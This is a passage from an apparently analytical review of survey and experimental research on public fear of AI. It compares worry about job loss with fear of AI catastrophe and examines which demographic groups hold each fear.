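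Sociotechnical blindness comes closest to catastrophe fear, but researchers don't agree on what it is. *Born to Fear the Machine?* describes it as fear of losing control over AI, including malfunctions, misuse and AI that acts on its own and escapes human oversight. Xu and colleagues describe it as concern that AI may distort relations between humans and machines. Wu and Wee (2026), in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, describe it as unease about opaque decisions, such as a grade that an AI tool gives without a reason. A teacher can be uneasy about unexplained grades without fearing a catastrophe, so a high score on this part can't count as catastrophe fear.

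Other scales have similar gaps. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) presents a 13-question prototype, developed with simulated answers, that has one part on jobs and another on AI becoming conscious. Fear of conscious AI is not the same as fear of catastrophe, since a conscious machine might be harmless and one without consciousness could still end humanity. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory* (2020) confirmed eight factors from 494 questionnaires. The number of AI anxieties that researchers report evidently depends a lot on what they ask.

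The closest thing to a scale for both fears comes from Sakarya University in Türkiye. For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) asked 1,151 adults 63 questions between July and October 2024. Six were about job replacement and three were about a "cybernetic revolt," in which AI acts on its own or dominates humans. A factor analysis of 806 people's answers, which allowed factors to correlate, produced nine factors, including separate ones for job replacement and cybernetic revolt. The same nine factors fitted the other 345 people's answers well.

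This is the most direct evidence that the two fears are separate, but they could still be closely related. One of Uğur and Dursun's checks requires each factor to explain more of the variation in its own questions than it shares with any other factor. Each of their factors explained at least 51% of the variation in its own questions. Two factors with a correlation of 0.7 share 49% of their variation (0.7 squared), so job worry and fear of a machine revolt could be that closely correlated and still pass.

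The sample came from mailing lists, social media and paper questionnaires in public places, so it doesn't represent any country's population. That matters less for testing whether the fears are separate than for estimating how many people are afraid. A bigger problem is that the factor reflects fear of losing control more than fear of extinction, since machines could revolt without killing anyone.

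Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that existential and immediate risks loaded on different factors. But the immediate risks included bias and misinformation as well as job losses, so the result separates fear of catastrophe from a broad group of present-day concerns and is weaker evidence about fear of job loss in particular.

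### Raising one fear and measuring the other

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, also ran the best experiments on whether one fear can rise without the other. They recruited 10,800 people through the research platform Prolific in 2024. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three studies, putting their hypotheses on record beforehand so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

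One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

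| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
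| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The figures show the effect of the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The headlines slightly raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in four moving up one point while everyone else stayed put. This was a change in belief about what AI can do, and some people may have changed that belief without becoming more afraid.

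The one worrying result is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which suggests that reading about extinction made immediate harms seem less important. The drop just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none of the effects were real, about three or four tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

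Study 3 tested the same effect with more people and found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Its published P value implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one. The drop in Study 2 may still have been real for some people or for some risks, because half of its participants were British and each rated one immediate risk, unlike in Study 3, where participants rated all of them.

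The other effects on immediate risks were all positive. In Study 1, the existential headlines raised belief that AI can cause immediate harm by 0.18, nearly two-thirds as much as they raised belief that it can cause a catastrophe. In Study 3 the ratio was about half, though the effect on immediate harm was no longer significant after the correction. Reading about extinction thus seems to have made people see AI as somewhat more dangerous in general, and especially as an extinction risk. Two separate fears that share some underlying unease would produce this pattern.

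It is less clear how much of this applies to jobs. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the headlines about present threats covered topics such as discrimination and misinformation, while job losses were among the present problems that concerned participants. The table gives effects for immediate risks as a group, so a rise in concern about bias could hide a fall in concern about jobs. A photo caption on the university's page says that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival, but the combined results can't support a claim that specific.

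The experiments also tested only one direction. To find out whether news of layoffs raises fear of extinction, researchers would need a group that reads only about job losses. The preprint *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* investigates whether stories about AI can raise job-replacement anxiety, which would be the first step in such a test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience's views of existential risk before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Adding a question about the other fear to either design would show whether a change in one fear accompanies a change in the other.

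Polls offer some evidence that the two fears can change separately. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race fell ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, while in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's, workers' worry about their own jobs barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The pollsters asked different questions, but if both fears came from a single attitude, they should have changed more evenly.

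### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the well-known complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's immediate problems. *AI and the falling sky*, for instance, argues that existential risk gets headlines and draws attention away from problems such as how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. If the complaint is right, campaigns about extinction could be weakening public concern about jobs.

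*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one of several versions of the complaint, in which talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it, and the hype and investment then distract from the harms AI causes today. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may then have caused the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, that money wouldn't necessarily take attention away from present harms.

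Another version concerns technology executives who warn of catastrophe while resisting regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* grants that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But it questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent, since they run very large companies and would get attention anyway.

Experiments with headlines can't test either version, because both are about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the question of effects on political agendas, funding and regulation. Even if every voter worried about both jobs and extinction, an agency with money for one research program would still have to choose between them.

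Even for individuals, the experiments are a fairly weak test. Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank risks in their earlier studies, but they judged the distraction claim mainly by ratings, which don't make people choose between risks. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the weeks of warnings in September 2026. It is reasonable to conclude that hearing about extinction doesn't make most people dismiss present harms, but the experiments don't settle whether it changes what they would ask a politician to do first.

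### Less likely but graver

People also seem to judge the two dangers differently. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 396 registered American voters and 118 AI experts about 18 scenarios (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). For each one, participants estimated the chance that it would happen in the next decade or two, from 0% to 100%, and then rated its impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic."

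The scenario closest to job worry was a major economic disruption that destabilizes labor markets, makes many skills obsolete and causes significant job losses. Three scenarios were existential: an AI government that most people would find unacceptable, the collapse of civilization, and human extinction. Voters and experts both considered the existential outcomes much less likely than other risks, including economic ones, but much graver.

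Hoes and Gilardi found the same difference in likelihood but no real difference in impact, perhaps because the scales differed. They asked how "significant" the impact of each outcome would be, which is a mild word for human extinction. When a scale has "catastrophic" at one end, people are very likely to put extinction there.

If the voter study is right, worry about job loss depends more on how likely the harm seems, and fear of catastrophe depends more on how terrible it would be. A strong year for hiring might then ease worry about jobs without affecting fear of catastrophe. But averages can't show that the fears are separate, because the people who think job disruption especially likely could be the same people who think extinction especially likely.

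Voters who rated an AI takeover of government as more grave also tended to give higher ratings to civilizational collapse (a correlation of 0.74) and extinction (0.66). Their ratings of terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons correlated with their ratings of terrorist attacks with AI weapons (0.71). Voters therefore seem to distinguish misuse from the existential outcomes, at least when they judge how bad each would be.

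Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that voters' likelihood ratings for catastrophic risks and for a financial meltdown were correlated above 0.5. This is weak evidence that economic fears are tied to fear of catastrophe, because the meltdown question's example was a stock market crash caused by automated trading systems with too much power and too little oversight, which describes losing control of AI. The researchers don't list job disruption and extinction among the closely linked pairs.

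### Evidence of a general unease

Other studies suggest that people who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about the others. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analyzed the answers of 5,255 American adults whom Pew surveyed in August 2024. Pew asked how concerned they were about job loss, bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information and reduced human connection.

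Concern about job loss was linked to other AI concerns about as strongly as those concerns were linked to each other. On a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, the links between job loss and the other concerns ranged from 0.33 to 0.38, and the links among the other concerns ranged from 0.33 to 0.45.

Rafe and colleagues then used latent class analysis. This method groups people with similar answers, whereas factor analysis groups questions. They found four classes. The largest, 43% of adults, mostly said they were "very concerned" about all six problems. Another 29% showed extreme alarm, and 18% were mostly "somewhat concerned" about everything. The remaining 11% were ambivalent about AI. The three largest classes differed much more in how worried they were than in which problems worried them.

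A study of nursing students in China had similar results using a measure closer to loss of control. Xu and colleagues gave the AI Anxiety Scale to 526 students in April and May 2026 and found that 53% had low anxiety in all four parts and 34% had high anxiety in all four. The other 13% were anxious about configuring and operating AI but as calm as the first group about job replacement and sociotechnical blindness. So one kind of AI anxiety can occur without the others, but no group was anxious only about jobs.

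Some of this apparent unease may come from people choosing the same answer all the way down a column of similar questions. It may also reflect a general tendency to worry, or at least to call things serious, rather than anything about AI. Rafe and colleagues found that the classes with more concern about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as bigger problems.

Pew's survey items didn't include extinction, so the study can't show that catastrophe fear belongs to the same general unease. It probably does to some extent, because headlines about extinction also made other AI harms seem more plausible. But the two fears could still be separate factors, as in the invented example above, where each fear had its own factor and people who scored high on one still tended to score high on the other.

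### Existential anxiety and fear of extinction

One study seems to link the two fears much more strongly. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia between July and December 2023. They measured existential anxiety on a scale from 0 to 13 and asked whether people genuinely feared that AI might soon replace them at work.

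| Fear of replacement by AI | People | Average existential anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 65 | 9.35 |
| Partially agree | 70 | 9.39 |
| Neutral | 65 | 8.97 |
| Partially disagree | 71 | 8.44 |
| Strongly disagree | 26 | 5.85 |

The 3.5-point difference between the top and bottom groups is far too large to be chance, with a margin of error of about ±1.1. But most of it comes from the 26 people who strongly disagreed. The averages of the other four groups differ by less than a point. A few people who were calm about everything could account for most of the pattern.

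The larger problem is that the questionnaire doesn't measure fear of extinction. It is a general psychological test with 13 yes-or-no statements about death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation. A typical one is "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Alkhalifah and colleagues adapted the test to AI by putting a phrase about recent AI development in front of each statement. None of the statements mentions the end of humanity. The paper's summary reports widespread guilt over potential AI catastrophes, but the statement about guilt mentions only "feelings of guilt."

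The added phrase doesn't seem to have worked. Almost half the participants, 143 people, said they weren't aware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT, yet 97% of this group counted as anxious about death in connection with AI. Their average score was 8.62, practically the same as the 8.65 for people who had tried a chatbot. People can't be anxious about developments they haven't heard of, so they were presumably describing their feelings about death in general.

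Oddly, the table also records 82 percent of participants as answering no to "I know life has meaning." Some may have misread the positive and negative statements in the English questionnaire, or the table may show the answers the wrong way around, so the scores should be read with caution.

The word "existential" causes much of the confusion. When AI researchers discuss existential risk, they mean extinction or something about as bad. In psychology, existential anxiety is distress about death and meaning. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, applies the term to threats to people's agency, professional roles and values. By that definition, someone who fears losing a career to AI could have existential anxiety without thinking about extinction. Ermut (2024), in *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, found no significant relationship between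 existential anxieties and attitudes to AI, which suggests that the two are largely unrelated. The Saudi figures are better evidence that people anxious about life in general also worry about their jobs.

### How many people hold both fears

The most direct test is to count people, and even without a full count, two published totals put limits on the answer. Let p be the share who hold one fear and q the share who hold the other. The share who hold both can't be larger than the smaller of p and q. It also can't be so small that the people with at least one fear add up to more than 100%. The share holding both therefore lies between

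max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of respondents were concerned about permanent job losses and 58% about the future of humankind. In Anthropic's survey, the figures were 64% for job loss and 27% for AI going rogue.

| Survey | Both fears | Only job worry | Only catastrophe fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 29% to 58% | 13% to 42% | 0% to 29% |
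| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 0% to 27% | 37% to 64% | 0% to 27% |

Sampling error aside, at least 13% of people in the first survey and 37% in the second worried about jobs but not about catastrophe. Neither survey's totals show that anyone feared only catastrophe, since everyone who feared catastrophe may also have worried about jobs.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll's published totals are not enough to settle whether the two fears are separate. If the fears were unrelated, 41% of people would hold both (71% of 58%). A larger share would mean that people with one fear are more likely to have the other, and a smaller share would mean that they are less likely to. The totals allow a correlation anywhere from −0.54 to 0.75.

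A large overlap can also be misleading. If 90% of people called each danger at least somewhat worrying, at least 80% would have to hold both fears, even if the fears were unrelated. Researchers therefore have to compare the overlap with p × q, the share expected by chance. The comparison is more informative when it counts only people who are very concerned.

Suppose the correlation in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were 0.35, close to the strength of the links that Rafe and colleagues found between job loss and other AI concerns. Then 49% of people would hold both fears, 22% would worry only about jobs, 9% would fear only catastrophe, and 20% would hold neither fear. Nearly a third of the public would hold just one of the two, even though the fears clearly tended to go together. This is only an illustration, since the measure for questions with five answers isn't quite the same as a correlation between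 two yes-or-no answers.

Pollsters could replace these estimates with an actual count by publishing how many people gave both answers. Anyone can already work it out for two of the academic studies, because Hoes and Gilardi have put their data online, as have Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The voter data are especially useful because the same people estimated the chances of both job disruption and extinction. The result would be rough, since weighting reduces the 396 voters to the equivalent of about 140, and it would describe opinion in 2023.

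## Finding who worries about jobs

If job worry and catastrophe fear are separate attitudes, different people may hold them, so each needs its own profile. Workers in occupations where AI can do more of the work are more worried about their own jobs, and Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about jobs nationally. But the polls contradict each other on age, gender and the effect of using AI, often because they asked about different people's jobs or included people without jobs.

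### Breakdowns and regressions

A breakdown gives the share of worried people in each group, such as men and women, or graduates and non-graduates. Most pollsters publish nothing more. But groups differ in several ways at once. Graduates tend to earn more, work in offices and use AI more often, and a breakdown by education can't show which of these differences is linked to worry.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 workers.

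| | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 400 people, 40% worried | 100 people, 40% worried |
| Manual workers | 100 people, 20% worried | 400 people, 20% worried |
| All workers | 36% worried | 24% worried |

AI users are 12 points more worried than non-users overall (bottom row), but only because most users work in offices, where people worry more. Within each kind of job, users and non-users worry equally.

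A regression makes the comparison within each kind of job for every characteristic at once. It fits an equation to the answers, which in this example is

predicted worry = a + b × (uses AI) + c × (office job),

where each characteristic counts as 1 if the person has it and 0 if not. The best fit is a = 20, b = 0 and c = 20. The number b is the difference between a user and a non-user with the same kind of job, which is what researchers mean by holding occupation constant.

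Both results are useful. A union looking for worried workers would do well to start with AI users, because they are worried more often than non-users. Someone who wants to know whether using AI makes people worry needs the regression, but a regression can control only for what the survey measured. It can also control for too much. If a law degree makes people worry because it leads to work that AI can do, controlling for occupation will make the degree look irrelevant.

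### Occupation and exposure to AI

The best evidence on occupation comes from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 and asked for the percentage chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. They then matched each occupation with an exposure score, which reflects how many of its tasks a language model could help someone do at least twice as fast without loss of quality. Workers in the more exposed half put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21% on average, compared with 16% in the less exposed half.

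That five-point difference is not large, and it is in what people expect rather than how worried they are. But Makridis found a gap in the same direction in Gallup's surveys of workers, using exposure scores from the same research, and that gap began to widen in early 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll found a similar pattern in March, with 32% of white-collar workers concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. All of the difference was in mild concern, since 9% of each group were very concerned.

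People worry about losing jobs to AI, but Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in layoffs through November 2025 in the occupations more exposed to it.

Exposure to AI doesn't fully explain who worries about their job. For *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked household heads in December 2025 how far they agreed that they were worried about losing their job to AI. About 10% agreed, twice as many as a year earlier. The share was 23% in consumer services and 21% in leisure services, but only 2% in education, though much of the work there is reading and writing. The survey covered about 1,300 people, so some of these industries must have had only a few dozen respondents, and their exact order isn't very reliable.

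### Education

American workers with a degree used to worry much less than those without one that technology would make their jobs obsolete. According to Gallup, 8% of graduates had this worry in 2021, compared with 24% of workers without a degree. By August 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the share had risen to 20% among graduates and was still 24% among workers without a degree.

Graduates are now more worried than everyone else on some survey questions but not on others. Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those with a high school education or less. It concluded that the most worried workers are those whose work overlaps most with what AI does. That may be right, but the survey asked about job loss as a harm of AI rather than about people's own jobs, and it included retired people.

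When Quinnipiac asked workers about their own jobs, 30% of both graduates and non-graduates were concerned, and non-graduates were more often *very* concerned (12% to 7%). Graduates were more pessimistic only about the country, where 73% expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 68% of people without a degree. CBS News (2026) found a similar gap between white graduates and white non-graduates in May (73% to 66%). Anthropic's result may therefore reflect how educated people see the labor market more than how safe they feel in it. The Boston Fed's figures are evidence against this, since 14% of people with doctorates feared for their own jobs, up from none a year before, but the survey was too small to have included many of them.

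### Whether using AI reassures workers

Studies seem to directly contradict each other on how using AI relates to worry about job loss. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it. The company suggests that experience may help people build skills that AI adds to instead of replacing, or learn what AI can't do.

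Makridis found the opposite. In most of Gallup's survey waves from 2023 to 2026, workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say that technology would very likely eliminate their jobs within five years. However, only 3% to 4% of all workers gave that answer, and the gap between the groups never exceeded 6.7 percentage points. Hartley and colleagues likewise found that people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% among people who didn't.

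Among AI users, Hartley and colleagues found that ten extra hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of job loss, holding broad occupation, age, gender, race and education constant. They controlled for occupation because exposed workers both use AI more and worry more. The association is statistically solid but modest, given that the median user spent only five hours a week with AI. In *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, Makridis (2026) ran several regressions and found that frequent use raised perceived risk by 3 to 12.9 points. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on what the researcher holds constant.

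Fear also varies with what people use AI for. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, 49% of the less fearful users had AI help with writing, compared with 34% of the more fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI do a core part of their job learn that it could replace them, while people who use it for drafts see it as a help. But a programmer and a manager who writes memos differ in many ways besides how they use AI, and this comparison doesn't adjust for those differences.

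One likely reason Anthropic got the opposite result is again the question, since the other surveys asked about respondents' own jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026) shows that perceived risk to one's own job and perceived threat to society can move in opposite directions. In Denmark and especially India, workers who used AI on the job thought their own jobs more at risk than other workers did (by a fairly small 0.28 standard deviations), but saw less threat to society (by 0.17). The paper contrasts these countries with others, so the pattern isn't universal.

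Another reason is that heavy users differ from other people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 62% of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI for their jobs, compared with 11% of those in households under $50,000, and the richest group was the least concerned about its own jobs. Higher income could therefore explain some of Anthropic's 16-point gap. Temperament probably matters too. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on Anthropic's list, which Anthropic attributes to the outlook of early adopters. People who dislike AI may also avoid it, in which case worry would explain the lack of use.

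The Boston Fed used a regression to compare workers by whether they felt AI had made them more productive, holding constant income, location, industry, age, education and gender.

| "I feel more productive" since AI arrived | Share of workers who had used or encountered AI | Estimated chance of fearing job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% |

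Workers who had handed none of their tasks to AI felt safe, and so did the few who gained a lot from it. The worried workers had started using AI but gained little, and 19% of them said they faced new and unmanageable expectations at work. If this pattern is right, using AI first raises worry and then lowers it for people who benefit. But the group that gained a lot included at most about 80 people, and confident workers may simply rate their own productivity highly.

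The evidence that AI use goes with more worry about one's own job is stronger than the evidence that it reassures people, because it comes from questions about people's own jobs and holds up in a regression. How an employer treats people seems to matter about as much. Makridis found that workers who strongly agreed that their organization cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected, were six or seven points less likely to expect to lose their jobs, even after accounting for other workplace factors. Because this compares different workers, optimism or good news about their department's future could explain both answers. A narrower finding, that the link between frequent AI use and fear was weaker among workers who felt respected or cared for, did hold up when Makridis compared the same workers over time.

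### Age

In 2024, young Americans were less likely than middle-aged ones to expect AI to cut jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* reports that the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The share rose eight points among people aged 30 to 49 and three among those aged 50 to 64. In the Bentley University survey, Gallup found that the share of under-30s who expected AI to cut jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share who expected it to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

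Polls in 2026 still disagree about how worried young adults are about jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in June and July whether AI would affect employment positively or negatively, while the other polls asked about the number of jobs.

| Expect AI to cut or harm jobs in the country | Youngest adults | Next group | Middle-aged | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll (by generation) | 81% | 71% | 67% | 66% (Boomers), 57% (born 1928–1945) |
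| Annenberg Public Policy Center (18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65+) | 69% | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| Pew Research Center (18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65+) | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| Gallup (18–29, 45–59) | 75% | – | 84% | – |
| CBS News (18–29, 30–44, 45–64, 65+) | 57% | 65% | 70% | 66% |

Young adults are the most pessimistic group in two of these polls, level with the middle-aged in Pew's, and less pessimistic in the other two. The 13-point gap between the youngest and the middle-aged in the CBS News poll is too big to be chance, because the margin of error is roughly ±8 points.

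CBS News suggests that young people are less pessimistic because they know AI better, but the young people in Quinnipiac's poll also know it better, and they were the most pessimistic. Careless answers could also explain the CBS News result, because it used an online panel, and people who click at random pull every result toward an even split. Its under-30s were the group most likely to say that government policy would *certainly* keep the use of AI appropriate (13%), and nearly the most likely to say that it certainly would not (23%). But about a quarter of them would have had to click at random to produce the 57%, if the rest had answered like people aged 30 to 44. That seems like too many, so the disagreement between the polls is probably real.

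Worry about one's own job follows a different pattern, and the results are easy to misread. In February and March, Annenberg asked adults how worried they were about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, and let them answer that they weren't working.

| Age | Worried | Not worried | Not working | Worried, among those working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 58% | 13% | 33% |
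| 30–49 | 44% | 48% | 8% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 42% | 30% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 18% | 73% | 31% |

The "worried" column shows only 8% for people over 65, largely because 73% of them had no job. The last column excludes people without jobs by dividing the worried by everyone who gave an answer about a job. For the oldest group, that is 8 / (8 + 18), or 31%, which is close to the figure for workers under 30.

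Retirement therefore accounts for most of the apparent fall in worry in old age. If people over 65 were as likely to be working as those aged 50 to 64, and those with jobs worried at the same 31% rate, about 22% of all people over 65 would be worried instead of 8%. The drop from the 50 to 64 age group would be about six points rather than 20.

The 31% figure for workers over 65 is uncertain because Annenberg interviewed only 290 people in that age group, and only about 75 of them could have been working. The margin of error is about ±14 points, so older workers could be anything from fairly relaxed to nearly as worried as people in their thirties and forties. They are also a select group, since it excludes anyone who lost a job at 63 and gave up looking. The higher figure for ages 30 to 49 is more reliable because it is 15 points above the figure for workers under 30, well outside the margin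 of about ±10.

Quinnipiac's poll of workers also found more worry among people in the middle of their careers than among the youngest, with 34% of millennials concerned about their own jobs, compared with 26% of Generation Z. But the figures were 25% for Generation X and 35% for working Boomers, whereas worry in Annenberg's poll declined steadily after 50. Both polls included few older workers, so neither can settle whether worry declines after that age.

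The same correction changes Annenberg's results on AI use. Among all adults, 26% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month were worried about their job or hours, compared with 31% of heavy users. But 43% of the non-users weren't working. Among people with jobs, about 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried, which puts non-users above heavy users. Only about 110 of the non-users had jobs, so these differences could all be chance. Either way, the original five-point gap isn't evidence that using AI makes people worry.

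### Party

Democrats expect more damage to jobs than Republicans do, but the size of the gap depends on whose jobs the pollster asks about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* gives the figures for its employed respondents.

| Whose jobs | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's | CBS News | 74% | 56% |
| The country's | Quinnipiac University Poll | 78% | 61% |
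| The country's | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 66% | 50% |
| Job loss as a harm of AI | Anthropic | 67% | 62% |
| The household's | Reuters, with Ipsos | 61% | 47% |
| One's own, among workers | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% |
| One's own, among workers | Quinnipiac University Poll | 24% | 26% |

The three polls about the country's jobs agree closely, but the two about people's own jobs don't agree at all, even though they were conducted at about the same time. Part of the reason may be that the two polls count Democrats differently. Annenberg assigns independents who lean toward a party to that party, while Quinnipiac reports independents separately, and 34% of them were concerned, a higher share than among either party's supporters. Annenberg's question also covered reduced hours. I would not expect these two differences to explain a 20-point disagreement, and chance probably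 also played a part.

Education can explain only a little of the 14-point gap between the parties in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, although Reuters points out that the Democratic Party attracts more college graduates. If 45% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had degrees, and graduates were 10 points more worried than everyone else, education would account for 1.5 points of the gap. Reuters also describes household worry as fairly even across education levels. A more likely explanation is that Democrats view AI in general more negatively. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans.

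### Gender, income and race

Quinnipiac found a wide gender gap among workers, with 39% of women and 23% of men concerned about their own jobs. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, even in a sample of 800, though nearly all of it came from women who were "somewhat" concerned. Women were also nine points more likely to expect fewer jobs in the country. Other polls found little or no gap. Men and women gave the same answer to CBS News (65%), Reuters reported little difference in household worry, and Gallup found similar levels among men and women in both 2021 and 2023. Occupation might explain part of Quinnipiac's gap if women in its sample more often had office jobs, but Quinnipiac published only the breakdown, not a regression that held occupation constant.

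Income seems to affect how strongly people worry more than whether they worry. In Quinnipiac's polling, 30% to 32% of workers in each income bracket below $200,000 are concerned about their own jobs, compared with 21% above that level. The share who are *very* concerned falls steadily, from 14% in the poorest households to 6% in the richest. Poorer households have less to fall back on, so the same risk is more frightening to them.

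Race gets less attention in these reports, though CBS News found that 69% of white adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 60% of Hispanic and 54% of Black adults. The question was about jobs in the country as a whole, so the results don't show that Black workers feel more secure in their own jobs.

People's reasons for working may also matter. *What is Work For?* found that people who work mainly for status or a sense of community were more worried about their own jobs, while those who work mainly for money were more worried about AI's effects on society.

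### Latin America

*Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses four waves of the Latinobarómetro survey, from 2017 to 2023, covering 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries. The paper runs separate regressions for each country and year, and keeps a characteristic only if it helps predict the answers of people whose data weren't used to fit the model.

Education was the most consistent predictor of worry. People with less education were more worried, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. Age predicted worry in only about a third of the regressions, usually with younger people slightly more worried. Gender mattered somewhat in 2017 and hardly at all after that. People in small towns tended to worry more than people in big cities.

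The difference over education may be due more to timing than to geography. Only the last of the four waves came after ChatGPT, and the later questions were about robots, which bring to mind factories rather than law firms. Gallup found the same pattern among American workers in 2021, with graduates far less worried than everyone else. Newer surveys could show whether Latin American graduates' worry has caught up since 2023, as American graduates' did within a year of ChatGPT's release.

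The link between political leaning and worry is harder to judge because Latinobarómetro changed its question. In 2017 it asked whether AI and robots would eliminate more jobs than they created, in 2018 whether robots would take a job from the respondent or a relative, and in 2020 and 2023 whether they would take the respondent's own job within ten years. People on the left were more worried in 2017 and 2018, but by 2023 the difference had faded or reversed. Opinion may have shifted, or people on the left may be more pessimistic about the economy than about their own prospects, as Democrats are in Quinnipiac's poll.

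None of these characteristics predicts very well whether any one person worries about their job. Cremaschi and colleagues also sorted people into four types by their background, trust in institutions and economic outlook. In 2023, 45% of the most trusting and optimistic type agreed that robots would take their job, compared with 48% of the most disillusioned. In a sample this large, even a three-point gap can be statistically significant.

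## Finding who fears catastrophe

People who distrust AI and the companies that make it are more likely to fear an AI catastrophe, and trust predicts this fear much better than income or education does. The evidence on media exposure is weaker. An alarming talk or article can change some beliefs about AI within an hour or so, but researchers haven't shown that everyday reading and viewing explains who is afraid.

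### Trust in AI, companies and governments

The most detailed evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organization, began in 2021. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers that 1,099 American adults gave from May to July 2023. Respondents rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. The paper used the average of the four ratings to measure each person's perceived risk.

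This measure covers more than fear of catastrophe, because someone who expects to lose a job to a robot could agree that robots may harm them personally. But people who agreed with one statement usually agreed with the others, so the average is still a reasonable guide to who fears catastrophe.

Bullock and colleagues used regressions to predict who supported slowing down or banning advanced AI, rather than who was afraid. But they ran each regression with and without perceived risk as a predictor, so readers can still work out who perceived more risk.

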